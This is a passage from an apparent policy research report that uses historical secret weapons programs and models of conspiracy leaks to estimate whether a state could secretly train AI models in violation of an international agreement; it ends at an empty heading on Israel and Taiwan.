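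Biopreparat is a better precedent for a secret AI program than the Manhattan Project. Its civilian cover gave its staff and suppliers an innocent explanation for much of what they saw. A secret AI program would have an even better one, because it would use the same equipment as thousands of legitimate customers.

### Could a program avoid building anything?

A secret program might not need new buildings, depending on how much computing power it uses. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week under favorable conditions. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 300 times as many operations. At the same rate per chip, 1,000 H100s could repeat that training run in about five weeks.

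The experiments beforehand would take longer than the final run. If the final run uses between a tenth and a quarter of a developer's computing power, as Denain and Wu's estimates suggest, the whole effort would use those 1,000 chips for about five months to a year. A state could fit that many chips into part of an existing data center. It could probably rely on the technicians already there, and it would need hardly any builders.

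Scher and colleagues are also unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a cluster of 1,000 chips. They think agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000, and that clusters of more than 100,000 are hard to hide, because of their size and power use.

This works only for a program with modest aims. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, is now far behind the frontier. Developers today train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a state trying to match them secretly would have trouble fitting that many into spare rooms. It might need fewer chips if its researchers found more efficient methods, but it would then depend even more on a small number of very good researchers.

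### What builders and suppliers might notice

A program that needs a new data center must either build it openly under a false description or hide it. An open site can use ordinary contractors, but the description has to be believable. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to be using $1 billion of computing power for weather simulations, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew the business. Builders such as electricians might not see the accounts, but the power supply could make them suspicious.

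Hiding the building takes more people, as in the underwater example, and gives them more unusual work. If a state puts a data center underground, somebody has to dig out the space and remove the heat, and a contractor who installs industrial cooling under a warehouse may well wonder why. The state would also lose some of the advantage of commercial cover, since normal data centers are not underground.

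Suppliers are a weak point for another reason. Nearly all the Manhattan Project's contractors were American companies working under wartime security rules. The companies that make advanced chips are few and spread across several countries, so most states would have to buy from firms whose employees they can't swear to secrecy. Data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal a hidden site. A state that wanted altered chips, for example to defeat monitoring features, would expose itself further. An interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design requires several approvals and physical testing, so many people at the manufacturer would normally know about it.

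The strongest reason to doubt the value of commercial cover is that an AI agreement could remove much of it. Buying 10,000 chips is unremarkable today because no law requires the buyer to tell other countries. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, states would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, keep a current register of them, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. A technician who found 1,000 chips in an undeclared building would not need to understand AI research to recognize a violation. Undeclared chips would be suspicious wherever they were found, much as undeclared enriched uranium is.

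The technician would still have to know that the building was undeclared, and the people running it would have every reason to hide that. They could also tell him that the site was secret for military reasons and exempt from the rules. A state that expected an agreement could stockpile chips beforehand, while buying them was still routine. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to find and declare the chips they already had. If a state hid some of its stock during that time, the foreign suppliers would know only that they had once made a normal sale, and inspectors would have to ask them where the chips went.

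## What did people inside those programs reveal?

Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project and the Soviet weapons programs revealed little, usually because they knew little. The worst leaks came from a few people who understood the work. The Soviet atomic project was a partial exception, because Western intelligence learned a lot about it from people who weren't central to it, including prisoners of war who had built its laboratories and German scientists whose letters home described the weather.

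### How the Manhattan Project kept its workers in the dark

Most Manhattan Project workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Managers let them discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. At Oak Ridge, young women sat at control panels and kept a needle within a set range, and nobody told them the machines were separating uranium.

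The Army also vetted staff, fenced off the sites and censored communications. But Shapin points out in *Loose Talk* that the most important people to restrict were the elite scientists, civilians used to talking fairly openly. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted on weekly meetings where they could discuss each other's work, because he thought they could not solve the hardest problems otherwise. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes this openness as an exception, confined to the site. As a result, the site with the most sensitive knowledge was also where one person could most easily learn what everyone else was doing.

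In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked newspaper editors and broadcasters not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or anything similar. The request was itself a clue for any editor who wondered why he had made it. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press still published an article about Los Alamos by John Raper, a reporter who had come across the town on vacation. He gave its name and location, identified Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and hinted at work on explosives.

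Groves worried more about a network radio program that discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion. In a passage from his memoirs, reposted as *Piecing together of bits of published information*, he recalled that, as far as his staff could find out, none of these lapses attracted any particular interest. On the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the New York Times quoted the chief censor calling the project the "best-kept single secret of the war," according to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. By then, two people had given the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

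### The spies and what they passed on

Four known spies worked at Los Alamos: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). A fifth man, George Koval, spied at other sites.

Fuchs probably did the most damage. He was a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation and worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates. The Los Alamos laboratory's history page *Spies* records that he gave his courier, Harry Gold, sketches of the plutonium bomb. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), the Soviets also learned the bomb's components and important dimensions from him.

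Fuchs had been a communist student in Germany during the rise of the Nazis, and *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) attributes his spying entirely to ideology. In his confession, Fuchs described dividing his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his spying. He kept them separate well enough that his colleagues were astonished to learn he was a spy.

Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he walked into the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944. He soon gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion. More than fifty years later, he explained that he had thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Wellerstein is wary of an explanation that came so late, and suspects that a teenager's ego had a lot to do with the spying. Hall may well have been arrogant, but notes taken from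 Soviet intelligence files show that he gave much the same reason in 1944, when he argued that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at the peace conference, so he does not seem to have made up the motive afterward.

Greenglass understood much less. He was an Army machinist who made parts for implosion experiments, and he passed on rough sketches and a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. He was a communist too, but family also drew him in. His sister Ethel's husband, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him.

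Seborer, an Army technician, passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Two of his brothers belonged to the same spy ring. The public learned about him 70 years later, when two historians wrote about his role in the CIA's in-house journal, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Koval differed from the others because Soviet military intelligence had trained him before he saw an atomic site. He grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, and returned to the United States as an agent in 1940. The US Army drafted him and sent him to Oak Ridge, where his job checking radiation levels took him through much of the site. He later worked in Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the device that starts the bomb's chain reaction. He seems to have acted out of loyalty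 to the country that had trained him. It is less clear what he passed on than in the other cases, but the Russian government valued it enough to honor him after his death.

Having several sources helped the Soviets as much as any single document did. Soviet officials feared that American intelligence might be feeding them a false design, but they could check Fuchs's version against Hall's. In all, spies sent them about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project.

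### What the security officers caught

The Manhattan District's counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of project information reaching unauthorized people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. That is roughly one case for every 320 people hired by August 1945. The agents also investigated about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage.

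Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and the usual punishment was a reprimand and a warning. Some cases came to nothing. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Two officers also questioned Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, about a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. Krash later called this preposterous, because anyone in the university's dining hall could see some of the world's most famous physicists having lunch.

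None of this caught a spy at Los Alamos, though one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. The District's internal history wrongly concluded that the agents had prevented any substantial amount of information from getting out, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

American and British investigators identified Fuchs only in August 1949, from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had deciphered. A year later the codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), wrongly reported that the FBI had identified and arrested every major figure in the wartime spy ring. The FBI suspected Hall but never arrested him, because the best evidence was in the secret cables and he had used a different courier from Fuchs and Greenglass.

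Agents did identify some spies at other sites. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, is about Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist. The FBI and Army intelligence both knew he was helping the Soviets, but they did not want to arrest him because charging him would have exposed the project.

After the war, Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on indiscretions and had not been set up to root out disloyalty. Compartmentalization similarly limits what a careless electrician can reveal, but does little to stop a disloyal physicist who needs the secret to do his job. Fuchs had access to the implosion work because he was doing some of it himself.

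### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union range from almost none to about three years. Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks the country could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, instead of in 1949. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 1994 that some estimates put the saving at about two years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, though he agrees that the spies removed a great deal of uncertainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify. He notes that the Soviets redid all the work independently, and that most of the labor in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium.

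It seems plausible that spies saved the Soviets a year or two. Soviet uranium ore was poor, so the faster choice was a plutonium bomb, which needs implosion. Without the spies, the Soviets might have had the plutonium ready before they knew how to detonate it. But we can't know whether their own designers would have solved implosion by the time the plutonium was ready. If they would have, the stolen design saved much less time.

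### What the West learned about the Soviet bomb

Western intelligence had no source inside the Soviet project comparable to Klaus Fuchs. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, by the CIA scientist Lowenhaupt, describes how American and British analysts pieced together a picture of the project without one. His account was secret until the 1990s.

The first leads on the Soviet atomic program came through German scientists. In 1945 the Soviets recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, led by a few good scientists, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on making uranium metal. British and American intelligence quickly worked out who had gone, but not where most of them were or what they were doing.

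The Germans' letters home were the best source. In a March 1946 letter to his son, Hertz mentioned the Soviet officer in Berlin who handled the scientists' mail, along with his address. That October, Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a town near Moscow, which suggested that the Soviets were processing uranium there. The Soviets had also flown Adolf Krebs, another German scientist, to Moscow for a job interview and then let him go home. He crossed to the West and confirmed that they were processing uranium at Elektrostal. He also reported that Hertz's group was working on separating uranium isotopes at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

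The Soviets tightened their rules after Krebs and several others defected. They censored the letters heavily and made every scientist use the same Moscow post office box as a return address. The letters still gave a lot away:

- **Weather.** A group of biophysicists kept describing the weather, probably because the censors left them little else to write about. British analysts compared each description with weather charts for that day, and about a dozen charts had only one region in common, a stretch of the Ural Mountains.
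- **Train times.** One man in the group described his journey there in detail. Analysts checked it against railway timetables and found one route that fit, which ended near Kyshtym. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was in the same area.
- **Gossip.** Several people wrote about a child's accidental death and an outbreak of scarlet fever. Since they must have been living in the same place, analysts could work out who belonged to which group.
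- **An eclipse.** In 1954 a woman told her aunt when a solar eclipse had begun and ended and how much of the sun it had covered. The details matched Sukhumi.

None of these people meant to reveal anything, and the censors presumably saw nothing secret in a letter about rain. But outsiders had hundreds of letters to compare, so Pozen's point about people who each know part of a secret applies to them.

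Procurement records showed more about the size of the project. In late 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to turn uranium ore into metal. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). A source at the factory then supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal. The quantities were enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

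In 1948, prisoners of war began returning to West Germany. Some had helped build the institutes near Sukhumi and could say where the institutes were. Soviet citizens with inside knowledge came later, and Lowenhaupt names only two whose defections greatly improved understanding of the program.

The first, a scientist code-named "Gong," arrived in 1949. He had worked on porous metal membranes for separating uranium isotopes, and he identified the physicist in charge of that research. He also mixed up the numbers of two secret laboratories, an error analysts eventually corrected by sorting the entire Moscow telephone book by address. The sorted book showed several hundred people, many of them famous nuclear physicists, listed under one laboratory's telephone numbers.

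"Icarus," a colonel who handled supplies in the security ministry, defected in 1950. He was not a scientist, but he was even more useful because he knew the people who did the buying. He gave the correct name, Sidenko, for the officer in Hertz's letter. American analysts then found a P. M. Sidenko who had worked at the Soviet trade office in New York from 1946 to 1948, and whose group had bought about $3 million worth of goods, apparently for the atomic project. Icarus also identified a Moscow warehouse, and in 1952 and 1953 the CIA traced a shipment of very fine nickel mesh there. The mesh was part of an order so large that its only plausible atomic use was separating uranium.

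The Soviets tried to make returning workers less useful by moving prisoners of war, and later the German scientists, to ordinary work for about three years before letting them leave. When the scientists went home to East Germany in 1955, the CIA and British intelligence were ready for them. Hertz and several other senior figures did not respond, but many of their subordinates did, and they remembered a remarkable amount. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he could not keep his Stalin Prize money.

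Returning prisoners had spoken of a uranium plant they knew only as "Kefirstadt," after the fermented milk people drank there. The scientists also identified this plant. It was at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals and had produced uranium for a bomb test in 1951. Although the plant employed thousands of people, its location had stayed secret for at least four years after it began operating. Interrogators also found the Germans' mathematics for isotope separation familiar and traced it to Klaus Fuchs's wartime papers.

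### Why the 1949 test was still a surprise

In July 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated the forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

Others shared the CIA's doubts about Soviet abilities. British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Compton, who had run the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets would need until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if they needed until 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

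In June 1947, the analysts calculated that the calcium was enough for two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed this warning, though it rested on good information from an insider, because prewar geological surveys had led them to believe that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to run the reactors. The Soviets had in fact found usable deposits in the Urals.

Lowenhaupt blamed hubris for this. Steury suggests that the analysts, most of them scientists, trusted hard data more than reports from secret sources. He also points out that none of the roughly 80 intelligence estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Poor analysis was therefore partly to blame, and a more attentive office might have done better with the same sources.

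But the German chemists and factory engineers who could show that the project was large did not know when it would have enough plutonium for a bomb. The Soviet scientists and officials who did know never told the West. Still, according to Lowenhaupt, the early reports encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a test two years before anybody expected one.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

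The Soviet biological program was far better hidden. It employed perhaps 70,000 people at its peak, yet no insider is known to have described it to the West until 1989, seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned it.

The Soviet biological weapons program hid its purpose behind cover stories, which the staff called legends. According to Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, the state gave every secret activity a peaceful or defensive explanation. Local residents heard that a Biopreparat institute did civilian research, while an official who asked too many questions heard that the work was secret because it was for defense against germ warfare. Only people with F clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had it.

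Scientists in the Soviet Union's anti-plague institutes collected dangerous bacteria in the field to protect public health, and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the military. Most had probably never heard of the biological weapons program they were supplying.

Accounts differ on how many others guessed. Zilinskas writes that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, dismissed this, saying that only a child could have failed to understand. Former staff have a reason to claim ignorance, so the truth may be closer to Domaradskij's view, at least for those who handled the pathogens. The KGB also gave staff a justification for the work. Everyone Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed had attended briefings that said the Soviet Union needed a program because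 the United States had a secret one, although the United States had ended its program in 1969.

Before 1989, an accident probably revealed more about the Soviet biological weapons program than any person did. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. The United States demanded an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for years. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons, but they greatly underestimated the scale.

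#### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In 1989, on a visit to France, he asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. He could describe the program, including his own institute's work and how Biopreparat was organized.

The British and American governments kept what Pasechnik told them quiet and complained privately to Moscow in May 1990. Soviet officials denied everything. Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered the written denial to the Foreign Ministry, and the deputy foreign minister told him he knew nothing in it was true. The public first read Pasechnik's name and story in a British newspaper in 1994, five years after he defected.

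Alibek himself defected in the fall of 1992, several months after President Boris Yeltsin ordered the program to end. He had run one of the largest weapons plants before he became deputy director, so he knew about mass production as well as research. Much of what the West now knows about the program came from him.

Even these two men did not know everything. Zilinskas notes that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know the highest-level decisions, such as how the military planned to use the weapons. When he and his colleague asked former weapons scientists who the target was, they could only guess from what military colleagues had told them, and many guessed China. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum that supposedly persuaded the leadership to expand the program, but friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him roughly what was in it. Compartmentalization slowed the spread of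 information inside the program but did not stop colleagues from talking to each other.

#### Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet chemical weapons institute in Moscow, where his job was to make sure that foreign spies could not detect traces of its work. In September 1992, when Russia was about to sign a treaty banning chemical weapons, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had developed a new and more powerful kind of nerve agent, now known as Novichok.

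Mirzayanov was a whistleblower, since he went public and stayed in the country. The authorities arrested him in October 1992 and put him on trial in 1994, but dropped the case within months.

### Did it matter more how many people worked or how many knew?

The number of people who knew what a program was for explains the loss of technical secrets much better than total employment does. Los Alamos had about 2,000 to 4,000 people and at least four spies, or one for every 500 to 1,000. At that rate, the Manhattan Project's 485,000 hires would have included about 500 to 1,000 spies. Historians know of only a handful outside Los Alamos.

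That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat. Soviet intelligence concentrated on scientists, and communism was more popular among young physicists than among construction workers. A spy with little to pass on is also less likely to appear in the records. But even if the comparison were off by a factor of four, the gap would still be very large.

Rank mattered less than access. Greenglass was a machinist and Seborer a technician, but both could take something useful from Los Alamos because of where they worked. A state that counted only senior scientists as informed would have missed half of the known spies there.

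Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, had 40,000 people. If the share with F clearance was the same as at its Vector institute, about 290 people had it, almost exactly the number OpenAI credited for GPT-4. The estimate is rough, since Vector may not have been typical and many people without clearance must have guessed the secret. But it suggests that a program with tens of thousands of workers can have an informed group the size of one AI model's contributor list.

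Total employment is a better guide to how outsiders learn that a program exists and where it is. Builders, supply officers, factory engineers and scientists who had never seen a bomb led analysts to the Soviet atomic sites. The calcium engineer in Bitterfeld only had to know what his factory made and where the product went. A program with 600,000 people has many such workers and leaves far more shipping papers than a smaller one.

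People in Biopreparat's outer ring revealed much less, perhaps because its civilian cover explained most of what they saw. No similar cover could explain the calcium at Bitterfeld. So a large workforce threatens secrecy most when ordinary workers can see something that has no innocent explanation.

### How far did closed borders and fear keep Soviet insiders quiet?

Closed borders explain much of the Soviet silence. The German scientists are the clearest example, because they had the same knowledge before and after they left the Soviet Union. For ten years the West got only censored letters from them, but within months of their return in 1955, many were telling interrogators everything they could remember.

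The timing of the biological and chemical disclosures supports the same conclusion. Nobody from the biological program is known to have defected between 1972 and 1988. Pasechnik left in 1989, when Soviet controls were loosening. Alibek and Mirzayanov followed in 1992, and Domaradskij's memoir appeared in 1995. The number of people who knew the secrets had not grown in the meantime, and had probably begun to shrink, since Mikhail Gorbachev ordered a gradual reduction of the biological program in 1987. But it had become easier for people to leave or speak, and they were less likely to go to prison for it.

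But Biopreparat's funding also fell in the same years, and the state its staff had served collapsed. Some of the staff may have talked because they no longer believed in the work or needed a new career, so it is hard to tell how much changes in borders and fear contributed.

After 1991, the Soviet anti-plague institutes ended up in several independent states. Zilinskas found that scientists outside Russia were much more willing to discuss their Soviet-era work than those in Russia, where revealing old secrets can still bring a prison sentence. The scientists outside Russia also knew less about the weapons program, so Russian law may have kept the most valuable witnesses quiet.

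But fear of punishment doesn't deter everyone. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass risked long prison terms or even execution to spy for the Soviet Union because they believed in its cause. The American project relied heavily on patriotism to keep people quiet. Its official history gives loyalty to the men at the front as one of the main reasons for protecting information, and that seems to have been enough for nearly everyone.

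The silence of the Soviet military's biological laboratories is the hardest to explain by closed borders alone. Russians have been able to travel abroad since the early 1990s, and Biopreparat's civilian scientists have given interviews and written books. Yet as of 2016, none of the military officers who ran the program had spoken about it except to deny it or claim it was defensive. They lived under the same laws as the Biopreparat staff who stayed in Russia, so the difference is probably due to military discipline, loyalty or continuing careers in the same closed institutes.

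## Do smaller groups keep secrets longer?

Smaller groups probably keep secrets longer, all else being equal, but nobody has good evidence of how much size matters. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate the effect of size. Grimes wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon come out, and his formula applies just as well to a covert program. But he estimated its key number from three poorly measured cases, and the small nuclear programs we know about don't follow any simple rule about size.

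### A formula for exposure

The formula depends on the *leak rate*, written p, which is the chance that one informed person exposes the secret in a given year. The chance that this person stays quiet all year is 1 − p. If N people know the secret and act independently, the chance that they all stay quiet is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the yearly rate of exposure and assumes that exposures happen at random times. If the group stays the same size, the chance that the secret is out by year t is

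L = 1 − exp(−tφ)

where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. For small groups, this is almost the same as counting person-years. If 500 people keep a secret for three years, there have been 1,500 person-years in which someone could have given it away.

His leak rates range from 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or one exposure for every 244,000 person-years, to 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or one for every 4,100. Over three years at the low rate, a group of 500 has about a 0.6% chance of exposure, while a group of 125,000 has about a 70% chance. At the high rate, the group of 500 has about a 29% chance.

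Those group sizes are close to the number of people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and the peak employment of the Manhattan Project. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because it treats every Manhattan Project worker as informed, and most were not. Even so, the smaller group would lose its whole advantage if each member were about 250 times as likely to talk as a member of the larger group. That is a large difference, but the leak rates from just three cases already differ by a factor of 60.

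#### The correction

Grimes also applied his formula, incorrectly, to groups that shrink as their members die. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the probability of the secret having come out rose and then fell for these groups, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The formula treated the group as if it had been its final size for the whole period.

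Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with an integral:

L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

This adds up the risk over time, using the number of people who know the secret at each moment. The results for groups of constant size stayed the same.

In a secret program, the number of people who know the secret is more likely to grow than to shrink, because people who leave still remember it. Suppose a program keeps 500 jobs filled and replaces 100 people a year. After three years, 800 people know. At the high leak rate, the chance of exposure by then is about 36%, compared with 29% if only the original 500 had known.

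Even after the correction, the formula understates the risk of exposure for large groups. Since φ is a probability, it can't be more than 1, so the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure after one year or 95% after three, however many people know. At the high rate, 125,000 people should produce about 31 leaks a year, so their secret would probably come out within a month.

Because of this ceiling, the result for a large group depends on the unit of time. In 2016, the formula gave a little over three years before exposure was 95% likely for eight drug companies with 714,000 employees. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) used nearly the same leak rate but counted in weeks, and the result for 14 companies with 887,000 employees was only 45 weeks. The extra employees explain little of that difference. The ceiling hardly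 matters for a few hundred people, since the 29% in the example would be 31% without it.

### Where the leak rates come from

Grimes took his leak rates from three American scandals:

- **PRISM**, an internet surveillance program run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013.
- **The Tuskegee study**, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. Peter Buxtun, who had worked for the service, exposed it in 1972.
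- **The FBI laboratory**, whose unreliable forensic work Frederic Whitehurst, an agent there, exposed in 1998.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having leaked by the time it did, and solved the formula for the leak rate, p. The only inputs are the number of people and the number of years. PRISM and the FBI laboratory both lasted six years, so their leak rates can differ only because of headcount. The NSA headcount used for PRISM is 60 times the FBI laboratory's, so the method gives the FBI staff a leak rate 60 times as high, regardless of what the two groups of people were like.

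These three cases therefore don't show that larger groups are exposed sooner. The smallest group kept its secret no longer than a group 60 times its size, and only a quarter as long as the Tuskegee study. But three cases are too few to show that size doesn't matter. Grimes concludes that secrets probably survive because few people know them, rather than because each person is unlikely to talk. He may be right, but his model assumes that larger groups are exposed sooner, so it can't be evidence that they are.

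#### How many people really knew?

The headcounts are mostly guesses. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff, and the Tuskegee figure is the recent number of officers in the whole Public Health Service. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved in PRISM. If 300 people knew, its leak rate would be 4.09 × 10⁻⁴, the highest of the three instead of the lowest. The FBI figure covers all the forensic staff, although only 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the center of the scandal. Counting only them would raise the FBI rate to about 4.4 × 10⁻³, more than a thousand times the published rate for PRISM.

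Grimes knew that his headcounts were probably too high. He chose them to lower the leak rate and give the supposed conspirators the benefit of the doubt. That makes sense for arguing that 400,000 people could not fake a moon landing, but it is much less helpful for judging a program of a few hundred people because it makes small groups look safer than they may be. At his low rate, 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure, compared with only 21 people at his high rate.

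The starting dates are also debatable. He counts Tuskegee from 1947, when doctors had an effective treatment and withheld it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the study deceived its subjects from the beginning, in 1932. Counting all 40 years would lower the leak rate to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, because the doctors published their results in medical journals.

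#### Leaks that go nowhere, and people who aren't alike

In the model, the first leak exposes the secret, but in all three cases people had spoken up before the exposure. According to Hagen, an AT&T technician alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to large amounts of data, and two NSA employees also came forward. Not much happened until Snowden produced documents. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before anything changed. Leaks are therefore more common than exposures. A state that broke an AI agreement could not count on early leaks being ignored in the same way, because a rival government has a strong reason to follow up a rumor that a newspaper would ignore.

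Using one leak rate for everyone is an even bigger simplification. Suppose 10 people in a group of 500 each have a 1% chance of exposing the secret in a given year, perhaps because they are angry about it and can copy the files. The other 490 have the low rate from PRISM. Those 10 people account for about 98% of the risk. Dismissing half of the other 490 would reduce the risk by only about 1%, and by less if being dismissed made some of them angry.

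In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, Chris Bauch, who edited the paper for the journal, defended the estimates by saying that three are better than none. The economist Richard Tol thought three were too few to support any conclusion. They do seem too few to show whether a small program is safer than a large one. Hagen, who is generally sympathetic to people who suspect conspiracies, accepts that a larger group is more prone to exposure if all else is equal. But he thinks all else rarely is, because groups also differ in how well they compartmentalize, how professional their members are and how easily they can deny a leak.

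### South Africa

South Africa's nuclear weapons program, excluding the people who made the uranium, had about as many people as an AI model's contributor list. The state arms company, Armscor, employed about 100 people on the program in the early 1980s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, and only 20 built the devices. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300, about half of whom worked directly on weapons. The program finished six nuclear devices.

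Armscor hid its weapons plant, called Circle, deep inside a vehicle testing site, behind a sign that read "Workshop." Only native-born citizens with no second nationality could get clearance. Managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof in case intelligence agencies noticed it. When Armscor later moved uranium out of Circle at night, it posted military guards along the road, but the guards made people living nearby wonder what was going on, and one demanded an explanation. Armscor withdrew the guards, and later shipments attracted less curiosity.

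How long the secret lasted depends on who it was kept from. South Africa's prime minister approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974. In the summer of 1977, Soviet intelligence spotted preparations for an underground test in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States. *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton, 1999) attributes the discovery to a satellite and notes that the South Africans had not tried to hide the equipment at the site. Visitors in the 1970s also reported that South African scientists were proud of their nuclear research and talked about it privately.

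Dan Smith writes in the preface to Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that most analysts in the 1980s assumed the program existed. But the National Security Archive (2006), which collects declassified documents, concludes that US intelligence failed to penetrate the program's secrecy. The two accounts are compatible because outsiders knew roughly what South Africa was doing but not where it was doing it or how far it had got. This makes the program a shallow secret in Pozen's sense.

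On March 24, 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program to parliament, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 19 years after the prime minister had approved it. South Africa had already dismantled the weapons. De Klerk was under some pressure to speak. South Africa had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1991, and the IAEA's inspectors grew suspicious when they saw how much weapon-grade uranium it had. Information about the inspections soon leaked to the press. The African National Congress, which according to the Wilson Center (2020) had campaigned against the program from exile, accused the government of hiding more.

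The formula is little help with this case. If 300 people had known the secret for ten years, the formula would put the chance of exposure between 1% and 51%, depending on the leak rate. No Circle employee seems to have exposed the program, which would be unsurprising anywhere in that range.

An earlier part of the program is better evidence that group size matters. South Africa began its uranium enrichment research secretly, in a small warehouse in Pretoria. As the project grew, more organizations and individuals learned about it, and the government decided that it could no longer hide its existence. In 1970 the government announced the enrichment plant but described its purpose as commercial, giving up a less important secret to protect the most important one.

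South Africa also shows that temporary secrecy can be enough. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that many conspiracies only have to stay secret until they achieve their purpose. By the time de Klerk revealed the program, South Africa had built its bombs, kept them through the last years of the war in Angola, and decided it no longer wanted them. A state that only needed to finish training an AI model might need secrecy for a much shorter time. At the high leak rate, a project with 500 people has about an 11% chance of being exposed within one year, compared with 29% within three. The secrecy would have to last longer if the state also wanted to hide the model while using it.

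### Israel and Taiwan

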